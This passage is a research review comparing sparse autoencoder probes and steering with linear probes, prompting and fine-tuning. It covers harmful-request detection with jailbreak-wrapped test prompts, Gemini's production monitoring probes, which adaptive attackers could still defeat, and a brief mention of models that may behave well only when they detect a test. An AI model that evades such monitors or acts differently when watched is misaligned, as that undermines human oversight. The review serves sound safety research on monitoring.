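To build such a probe, a researcher runs the labelled prompts through the model and the SAE, then ranks each latent $i$ by how much its average value differs between the two classes:

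$$d_i = \left|\,\bar{z}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{i,\text{harmless}}\,\right|$$

The researcher keeps the $k$ latents with the largest $d_i$ and fits a linear probe, called a $k$-sparse probe, on their values instead of the full activation vector. Smith and colleagues also tried choosing the latents with an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights and got similar results.

Most of the scores below are AUCs. The AUC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on the threshold the researcher sets for flagging a prompt.

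### The DeepMind study

Smith and colleagues probed layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled requests by the user's intent, so a harmful request counted as harmful even when a jailbreak worked and the model complied. They also wrapped some requests in instructions that make them innocuous, such as asking how many words the text contains. A probe that relies on alarming vocabulary will misclassify these.

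| | Training data | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | "AIM", a role-play prompt, a "cocky genius" prompt, a machine-generated suffix | "Evil confidant", the "Pliny" prompt |
| Harmless rewrites | Count the words; ignore one numbered instruction | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

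The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 latents, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new data of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

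The team suspected that the SAEs underperformed because Google had trained them on ordinary text and not on real chat responses. Training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones each closed roughly half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the activations $x$. This probe can use every latent at once, so any shortfall comes from information the SAE discards. Its AUC was lower than the dense probe's by 0.0018 on the in-distribution test and by 0.048 out of distribution, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. Given a harmful and a harmless request out of distribution, the dense probe ranks them the wrong way round in about one pair in 1,000, and the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction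 does so in about one in 20.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAE may have missed or blurred the relevant directions. Or it may have latents for misleading cues as well as for the real ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true.

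The team changed its plans because several other projects had reached similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for SAE probes. Farrell and others found SAEs disappointing at removing knowledge from a model, Wu and others found them uncompetitive at both steering and concept detection on the AxBench benchmark, and Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The clear wins for SAEs were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-matching patterns) in its code.

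In the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, one loss lowered a sceptical reader's probability from 0.2 to 0.12. Four independent losses bearing on one claim, that SAEs are better for acting on concepts people can already name, would lower it to about 0.02. The real losses were not fully independent, since different groups often used the same publicly released SAEs, so the true drop should be smaller. Smith and colleagues argued similarly that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat baselines.

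They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a game changer and that the field had probably over-invested in them. They moved to other subjects, including comparing versions of a model and studying models trained to deceive. They recommended that people who continued with SAEs work less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on the faults that make SAEs perform worse in practical tasks. They were also surprised by how well the linear probes worked, and thought developers could already use them for monitoring that takes little compute.

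### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A single task may happen to suit a method poorly, so Kantamneni and colleagues ran their tests on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, chosen for variety and difficulty. These included telling whether a headline had run on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The team worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

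They wanted to measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available, and called their procedure the quiver of arrows. The practitioner starts with five kinds of classifier on raw activations: logistic regression (the standard linear probe), logistic regression after compressing the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks whichever does best on validation data and records its score on separate test data. The researchers then add SAE probes with 16 and 128 latents to the quiver and repeat the procedure. The gain from SAEs is

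$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines and SAE probes}) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(\text{best of baselines})$$

where "best" always means best on the validation data. $\Delta$ can be negative, because an SAE probe may look good on validation data and then disappoint. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

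The researchers had expected that, since an SAE loses information and a dense probe with plenty of data has little need of help. They hoped SAEs would pay off where a dense probe is hard to train, and tried four such regimes:

- scarce data, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples
- unbalanced classes, with between 5% and 95% positive examples
- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped
- shifted data, with eight tasks tested on material such as translated prompts or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

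The quiver selects probes by their validation performance, so it doesn't work for the last two regimes, where the validation data no longer resemble the test data. For those, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of the four regimes, even though practitioners following the quiver procedure would have picked them for as many as 40 datasets at some settings in the first two. On shifted data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

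In one task with shifted data, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" well in English did much worse in French. Its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts. The latent's description mentions living rooms but not the language. When the researchers tried 15 translations of the phrase, the latent was most active on the English one and not active at all on the French one.

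### Wins that disappeared

The lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, described how they got these results in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had wanted SAEs to do better than the baselines. Several times they found a promising result, looked harder for a baseline, and saw the advantage shrink or disappear.

SAE probes seemed to be ahead on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers had taken the highest test score among the methods for each dataset. Adding a method can never lower that maximum, so even a useless probe looks helpful whenever it scores highest by chance. When the researchers had to choose by validation score, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better.

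SAE probes held an advantage for longer when the probes used the whole prompt. In preliminary work, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al.) reported that SAE probes could slightly outperform probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. The SAE probe used each latent's highest value across the prompt, and the baseline did the same for each coordinate of the raw activation vector. This is a poor way to use raw activations because individual coordinates have no particular meaning, so their maxima come from unrelated tokens.

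When Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum of each latent over the prompt, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a baseline that could also read every token. Write $x_t$ for the activations at token $t$. The attention probe learns one vector $q$ that decides how much each token counts and another, $v$, that scores it:

$$s = \sum_t a_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_{u} \exp(x_u \cdot q)}$$

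When the attention probe was included among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Some datasets may suit SAEs, but a practitioner has no obvious way of knowing which. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* relied on a single dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't obtain, so they couldn't check whether it suits SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were steadily better at reconstructing activations, but they were only slightly better as probes, and that trend was not statistically significant. The researchers say a better-optimised SAE probe might still beat the baselines, but that anyone who tries to build one should put equal effort into the baselines.

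### Finding misleading cues in datasets

Although SAE probes did worse at detection, both groups still thought SAEs were useful for inspecting the data. The question-mark example above is one of the formatting differences that Smith and colleagues found in their data. They noticed that a latent for question marks was among those that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and they doubted they would have seen this from linear probes alone. Removing such cues made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, because the dense probes were trained on data that had been cleaned with the help of SAEs.

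An SAE used this way doesn't have to be trained on the model that the researcher plans to monitor. The cue is in the text, so a researcher can look for it with a small open model's SAE and then train the probe on a much larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in published datasets. In one, a single latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and the sentences it flagged did look ungrammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label in 25% of cases.

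Only SAEs seemed able to expose flaws in a dataset until Neel Nanda, who supervised the project and also worked on the DeepMind study, suggested a check. The researchers ran the linear probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation. On CoLA, most of the sentences labeled grammatical that a linear probe marked as ungrammatical really were ungrammatical.

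The SAE's one remaining advantage on CoLA was that its single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe on mislabelled sentences. The two had about the same accuracy over all the relabelled sentences, so the latent must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled ones. The latent is therefore more useful for finding labelling mistakes than for judging grammar.

This fallback claim therefore no longer holds in its strongest form, that the job requires an SAE, but SAEs may still make the job easier. Kantamneni and Engels say that finding the cues with SAEs was considerably easier in practice, because websites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of the latents. A linear probe has one direction, so it may reveal only the most important cue, while an SAE can reveal several. Kantamneni and Engels suggest measuring this advantage by having people do a lot of interpretability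 work in a short time. The latent descriptions still need checking. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but it was labeled as responding to the names of researchers.

### Whether probing is a fair test

Marks objected to the DeepMind study because even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalise better. Nanda disagreed. He separated the early hopes for SAEs into finding things nobody had thought to look for, representing concepts crisply, and breaking a model's activations down completely. The probing study tested only the last two, and he thought an SAE that achieved both should have done better.

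Marks did accept one kind of probing experiment as fair, in which people read the latents' descriptions and judge which to keep, as his own team had done with SHIFT. Kantamneni and colleagues ran something close to this on three of their shifted tasks, with OpenAI's o1 in place of a person. The model ranked the probe's eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only one latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, and they concluded that the third needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift itself. Three tasks are not many, but the results suggest that the bigger problem was relevant latents that stop working on new data, like the English-only one for living rooms.

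A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the benchmark tests a concept people defined, whereas an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model uses. The model may use a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. An SAE that found this concept exactly would score worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on the human labels, even though it would be a better guide to the model's behaviour. The commenter proposed testing how well SAEs predict what the model will do after reading part of a prompt, such as whether it will refuse.

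Another commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post listed reasons why an ideal SAE could lose to the baselines in their tests. The researchers used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there on average. If the model represents a concept more clearly at another layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related directions at layer 20, which a sparse probe can't do. The model may also have no single direction for something like logical entailment at any layer. Someone who replied accepted the point about layers in principle but doubted that it would make much difference.

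Most of these arguments defend SAEs as accounts of how a model works, which doesn't support using them to detect harmful requests. For detection, the human definition of harm is the right one because it is what the company wants to detect, and it doesn't matter whether the SAE or the concept caused the lower score. The complaint about layers is relevant to detection, since a practitioner can choose the layer.

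Dense probes have a weakness of their own, which *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines. It concerns new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose a model squeezes three concepts into two numbers, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and a probe has to detect the third. If each training text contains only one concept, the probe can add the two numbers and raise an alarm above 1.2, since the totals are 1, 1 and 1.4. A text with the first two concepts together has activations $(1, 1)$, a total of 2, and sets off a false alarm. Every other linear probe that fits the training texts has the same fault, because

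$$(0.6,\ 0.8) = 0.2\,(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.4\,(1, 1)$$

A linear score for the point on the left is the same weighted average of the scores for the points on the right. If the third concept scores above the threshold and the first two score below it, then $(1, 1)$ must score above it. A single SAE latent is also a linear function with a cutoff, so it would make the same mistake. In the paper's experiments, SAEs also failed to recover the underlying concepts, but sparse coding, which searches for the best few directions separately for each input, succeeded. So outperforming SAEs doesn't show that probes are good enough.

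### Monitoring in 2026

Google now runs activation probes on user-facing versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and say their findings informed the deployed ones. All the probe designs they compare read raw activations. One of their starting points was the attention probe, the baseline that had removed much of the SAEs' advantage, which they credit to Kantamneni and colleagues.

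These probes were more fragile than the near-perfect scores of 2025 might suggest. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. A probe that averages its score over all tokens, for example, can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. If ten harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is positive only when the prompt is shorter than 60 tokens. Attention probes instead raised too many false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues did better with designs that take the highest score, either from single tokens or from short windows of text. Their best probes had error rates comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini for only the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars. None of these methods significantly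 reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) raises a doubt about the harmful-request task itself. Its probes ranked prompts about as well on a model's successors as on the model they were trained on. They also clearly beat keyword matching on prompts written to defeat keyword matching, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't carry over to another, a failure that AUC can't reveal. These results lower confidence in dense probes as finished products, but they aren't evidence for SAE probes, which would have to pass the same test.

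*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) makes the most direct new comparison, using 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. It turns latents into yes-or-no signals and combines a few of them into a short logical rule. For example, a rule might classify a message as spam if one of several latents has been active and another has not. The table gives average accuracy and the memory each probe needs.

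| Probe | What it reads | Accuracy (%) | Memory (KiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84 | 987 |
| SAE probe, 16,384 latents | Layer 20, last token | 81.66 | 115,261 |
| Logical rule, about 4 latents | All 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49 | 26 |

The activation probe beat the full SAE probe on 21 of the 24 tasks. The logical rule came close to the SAE probe while using a tiny fraction of the memory, but it could draw on far more of the model. When restricted to layer 20 and the last token, the rule scored 74.02%. The commenter who complained about layers was at least partly right, since SAE-based rules gain a lot when they can use any layer, and only 2.7% of the latents in the rules came from layer 20. Spanioli and David did not let the activation probes do the same, so their study can't show whether the gap would close.

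The rules beat the full SAE probe by 2.57 points on tasks that depend on which concepts a text contains, such as spotting spam, but did worse by 5.58 points on tasks about relations between statements, such as detecting paraphrase. They also save less memory when compared with a plain linear probe, which needs 113 KiB. With 1,000 monitors running at once, the rules kept 97–98% of the model's normal speed, and linear probes served in the same way kept 95–96%. The rules' remaining advantage is that a person can read the whole rule. Spanioli and David have not tested whether this helps people more than reading the largest weights of a linear probe.

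*Qwen-Scope* (2026) makes a related argument that SAE latents are convenient, because a few that are active more often on toxic than on clean text can serve as a toxicity classifier with no further training. But choosing those latents requires labelled examples, which can also be used to build a classifier without training by taking the difference between class means.

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from industry. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect personal information in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Goodfire reports that SAE probes trained on synthetic data generalised to real data much better than other probes, and performed comparably to language models acting as judges at far lower cost. This is the kind of win that Smith and colleagues had looked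 for, on a task with a practical use. If privacy kept real messages out of the training data, it also fits Marks's advice to look for tasks where something prevents people from getting the right data. But the two companies that built the system also ran the comparison, and the history of max-pooled latents is a reason to want an outside group to repeat it with attention probes included.

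## Steering a model: SAE latents against prompting

Unlike a detector, which has to recognize that a text is angry, a steering method has to make a model write angrily while still doing what the user asked. A simple way to try this is to tell the model to be angry. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Potts points out that Anthropic didn't compare its Golden Gate chatbot with simple prompting, yet he thinks the chatbot led the whole field to adopt SAEs as its main tool.

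### How a latent steers

To steer with an SAE, a researcher looks for a latent whose description matches the concept, usually on Neuronpedia, and holds that latent at a high value $\alpha$ while the model runs. Let $z_f$ be the latent's normal value and $d_f$ its direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so Templeton, Conerly and colleagues add back the part it missed:

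$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}(z_{\text{edited}}) + \big(x - \hat{x}(z)\big) = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

The two reconstructions differ only in one latent, so all other terms cancel. If the latent would otherwise be inactive, $z_f$ is zero and this is ordinary steering, $x + \alpha v$, with $d_f$ in place of $v$. The SAE contributes only a direction, which, unlike a difference in class means, requires no labelled texts.

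Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show how much the effect of steering depends on its strength. When they moderately amplify a latent for hair while a model continues "She saw a", the model describes a girl whose hair is a mess. At a high strength, it repeats the word "hair".

Prompting and fine-tuning are the natural baselines for SAE steering because developers already use both to control what models write. A prompt may take only a sentence. Fine-tuning needs examples and a training run, though a method called LoRA reduces the compute needed by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Training SAEs is expensive by comparison. Potts estimates that the training compute for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. Gemma 2 users get those SAEs free,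 but for another model somebody may have to pay to train new ones.

### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison between SAE steering and prompting on a large scale. They tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent. This favours SAEs, since someone who starts with their own concept may find no latent for it.

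GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the labelled texts. For each concept, it worked the concept into its answers to some ordinary requests and answered others without it. The detection test also contained hard negatives, which use a word linked to the concept but in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be about banks that lend mortgages.

For steering, the researchers took ten requests per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday instructions. They used half to choose the steering strength and half to score the result. In the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the researchers put it in front of the request. An LLM judge then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

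$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{c} + \dfrac{1}{i} + \dfrac{1}{f}}$$

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 has a harmonic mean of 1.5. An answer with 2, 0 and 1 has a harmonic mean of 0, although its ordinary average is 1. This happened in a later experiment, when researchers steered Gemma towards China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model recommended the Forbidden City.

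The table gives each method's average over the four layers. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, and detection is an AUC.

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning, 2B model only | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
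| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, matched by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, picked with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | not tested | 0.914 |

SAE latents scored lower at steering than prompting, every kind of fine-tuning, and the difference in means, which uses the same kind of intervention with a direction that takes a few lines of code to compute. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction on the labelled texts and scored more than three times as high as the SAE latents.

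When the researchers used labelled texts, rather than Neuronpedia descriptions, to find the latent that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the descriptions were probably poor. Steering didn't improve. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was the worst steering method in the table. A direction that detects a concept well is often a poor way of producing it. A classifier that only counts words did about as well at detection as the best latents, so the detection scores are less impressive than they look.

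Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes almost entirely from the larger model. On Gemma 2 2B, both average about 0.71. On the 9B model, prompting rises to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77, while the SAE score stays near 0.165 on both models. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but larger models tend to follow instructions better, so prompting may well be a stronger baseline on today's models than on these.

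### What an intervention costs

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, had reached a similar conclusion in an easier test. They wanted a kind of upper bound, so they chose ten topics that a program can check by looking for a word, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco. They wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, that left room for any of these topics. An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the output. Llama 3.1 8B rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated well with people's (between 0.71 and 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text).

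They tested SAEs, linear probes and difference-in-means steering on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also tested the logit lens, which multiplies an activation vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens score highest. To steer with the logit lens, they ran this calculation backwards, starting with the tokens they wanted and working out a change in the activations. The tuned lens adds a trained correction to the logit lens.

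Every method could produce the topic if the researchers pushed hard enough, but pushing harder made the text worse. The lenses did best, with the topic appearing in roughly 50–60% of outputs whose coherence stayed close to normal. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to have a reasonable effect. All of these methods did worse than a prompt asking the model to talk about the topic. (Prompting couldn't be tried on GPT-2 small, which doesn't follow instructions.)

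A keyword search can find the ten topics, but real users want subtler changes. The researchers therefore also tested religious language, gendered language and answering in French. Prompting generally beat SAE steering on these too, by the widest margin in French. An SAE intervention for religion made one model claim that the piano is "actually a Christian Muslim". Other SAE outputs became repetitive.

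Bhalla and colleagues attribute much of the SAEs' poor steering to noisy labels. One latent labeled as referring to coffee sometimes represented beans, so amplifying it didn't reliably produce text about coffee. They think probes and steering vectors failed because of spurious correlations in the training sentences. Every probe had classified its test sentences perfectly, so that test didn't predict the failure.

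They also compared the directions in which the methods pushed the activations. SAE directions were fairly similar to those from probes and steering vectors, and nearly at right angles to those from the two lenses. The researchers suspect that SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to capture what the model has already processed, while the lenses capture what it is about to output.

### Choosing latents by what they do

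Arad and colleagues use the same distinction in their reply. They argue that AxBench tested the wrong latents, because people choose latents by reading the texts that activate them. They separate input features, whose activity tracks the words in the model's input, from output features, which change the words it generates.

To measure a latent's effect on the output, they apply the logit lens to its direction and list the 20 tokens it favours most. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and look at the likeliest of those 20 tokens. If it now has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the output score is approximately

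$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled texts. The hair latent scores 0.81. A latent that responds strongly to the word "primary" scores 0.000005, and when the researchers amplified it, the model ended up repeating "school". Few latents scored high on both measures. In the two Gemma 2 models, input features were mostly in the first half of the layers, and output features in the last third.

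The researchers took AxBench's 500 concepts for each layer of Gemma 2 9B and dropped the latents with low output scores. They used AxBench's published figures for the other methods.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 (Arad) | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, no selection (Arad) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
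| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The selected latents beat the difference in means at both layers, but beat ReFT-r1 only at layer 31. They didn't beat LoRA, LoReFT or prompting at either layer, and they scored about half as high as prompting. The paper reports the layer 20 result as 90.7% of the best comparable method, which matches the ratio to LoRA. The ratio to ReFT-r1 is 86.7%.

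The headline improvement of two to three times comes from comparing the selected latents with AxBench's published SAE scores. But when Arad and colleagues reran the SAE baseline without selection, it also scored much higher than AxBench had reported. They suggest that they may have drawn different requests, or that the LLM judge is unstable. Compared with their own rerun, selection improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Rerunning the test nearly tripled the score of an unchanged method at layer 31, so we can learn little about small differences by comparing a new SAE score with old scores for other methods. We don't know what LoRA or the difference in means would have scored on the same requests.

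Dropping latents also drops concepts, so the SAE's average covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages cover all 500, including awkward ones. In a separate test on random latents from every layer, a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. A user can't steer toward a missing concept with this method, but can still write a prompt for it. A fair comparison would score the other methods on only the surviving concepts or count the rejected ones against the SAE.

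Output scores help researchers who have decided to steer with an SAE choose which latents to try. Removing the same number of random latents made no significant difference, and both Gemma models produced the intended tokens more often as the threshold rose.

### Choosing latents with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) go further in *Steering LLMs?*, claiming in the full title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines", a reply to AxBench's subtitle. They suspected that the language model's descriptions of the latents were bad, so they replaced them with tags people had put on their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

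For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They scored the match between latent and tag with a version of F1 adjusted to make rare and common tags comparable. F1 is high only if the latent is active on most posts with the tag and on few others. Then they removed tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs.

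The model was again Gemma 2 9B, this time at layers 17 and 32. The researchers tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, trying 20 strengths on 20 requests and using cross-validation to avoid scoring a latent on the requests used to tune it. On several forums, the SAE latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, which would also put them well above AxBench's figures for the difference in means.

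Prompting was the only baseline the researchers ran on the new tags, and it still outperformed the SAE latents. It also scored higher on these tags than on randomly chosen Neuronpedia labels, possibly, the researchers say, because the model understands simple labels like "baseball" better. This weakens the comparison with LoRA, whose score comes from AxBench's harder labels and from other layers, because LoRA might have improved on the easier labels too. The title's claim therefore rests on baselines that nobody ran on the same concepts.

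The method also depends on thousands of labelled posts. As with the toxicity latents in *Qwen-Scope*, one could use the same labels to compute a difference in means or train a LoRA, so a fair comparison would give these baselines the posts too. SAE steering was initially attractive because it needed no labels, but its best results so far need many. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are often not the best for steering, and suggests considering latents whose directions resemble a probe's, which again requires labelled texts.

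Jørgensen and Hansen make more modest claims in the body of the paper than in its title. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in a product, and their results fit this description. The latents came close to prompting when judged only on whether the concept appeared, but they still scored lower overall, so most of the gap must be in fluency and in following the request. When the researchers steered towards birds and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model said his parents were thrushes.

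They also found that the judge made mistakes. After they amplified a latent tagged "training", the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and the judge scored it 0 on whether it included the concept. Such mistakes would lower the scores of SAE latents more than those of prompts, because a latent can express its concept in odd ways. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured some methods.

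Jørgensen and Hansen tried to repeat the result on Llama 3.1 8B with publicly available SAEs but could not steer the model well. The best results for SAE steering still come from one model, Gemma 2 9B, and one set of SAEs.

### Whether readable latents steer better

Supporters of SAEs often assume that if people can understand a latent, they can also steer a model with it. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability much as Cunningham and colleagues had, by how well a language model could predict the latents' activity from their descriptions. For steering, they used AxBench's score.

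The researchers compared every pair of SAEs and counted how often the one with the better interpretability score also steered better. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents per token ($\tau = 0.54$), and disappeared for those with more than 500. It was slightly negative, though not significantly so, among gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly.

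These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't directly show whether latents with clearer descriptions steer better than others in the same SAE. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing this by selecting individual latents. They amplified each latent, measured how much the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens changed, and favoured latents that caused large changes in either direction. They report that this improved steering by 52.52% over Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected latents, interpretability was no longer linked to better steering, and in some cases the link was negative.

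Part of the 52.52% may come from the procedure, because the researchers tested several tiers of latents for steering and kept the best tier for each SAE. But even if the whole gain carried over to the best result in Arad's table, the score would rise from 0.546 to 0.83, still below the 1.075 for prompting. The interpretability finding matters more for repurposing claims. SAE steering appeals to people partly because they know what they are amplifying. If the latents that steer best are no easier to understand than the rest, a user who chooses latents for strength loses some of that advantage, and only performance is left as a reason to prefer SAE steering to LoRA or prompting.

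### When prompting is not an option

Prompting is a fair baseline unless the user has a reason not to prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen say it can seem unfair, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. But that training has already happened, so a person who wants a poem about baseball benefits from it with no extra work, and a method that can't match prompting isn't worth using.

The simplest reason to steer with a latent instead of a prompt is that the model, like GPT-2 small, can't follow instructions. This is rare outside research, though people who study models before post-training do encounter it. Another reason is that the researcher isn't trying to control the model. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest amplifying a latent to check its label. If amplifying a latent labeled "baseball" fills the output with baseball, the label is probably more than an accident of the texts used to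 choose it. A prompt can't check the label because it reveals nothing about the latent. But for this purpose the method should be compared with other ways of checking labels, and its rank on AxBench matters little.

Steering is most interesting when a prompt would spoil the test. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, but telling it that this is not a test may make it more suspicious. Researchers have instead suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, which raises the question of whether random directions would have had the same effect. Prompting has a similar problem when the question is what a model would do if it were angry or sincerely believed a falsehood. The prompted model may be playing a part, in which case its answers show how it thinks an angry model behaves.

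In such cases it is reasonable to leave prompting out of the comparison, but whoever claims the exception should show that it applies by trying the prompt and looking for signs that the model has recognised it, for example in its written reasoning. They should also try less obvious prompts. A researcher can make a test look more realistic without mentioning tests, and if this works as well as steering, steering is unnecessary. The steered model should be checked just as carefully, because it may also react to the intervention in ways that spoil the test.

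The remaining alternatives to SAE latents put no instruction into the text. They include the difference in means, ReFT-r1 and LoRA. A fair comparison would test all of these methods with the same labelled texts, concepts and requests. It would also compare them at equal coherence, as Bhalla and colleagues did, because a method can always produce more of a concept by making the text less coherent. None of the replies to AxBench meets all of these conditions. On the published figures, well-chosen latents do better than the difference in means but worse than LoRA, so leaving out prompting improves the SAEs' ranking but does not put them first.

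The SAE therefore has its best chance with a concept for which we can't write a prompt or get labelled examples. AxBench shows that such concepts are unusual, since a cheap language model wrote examples for hundreds of concepts given only their names. The model can't do this for a concept that nobody has named yet, but an SAE might contain a latent for one.

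## Generating hypotheses from text: SAEs against language models and topic models

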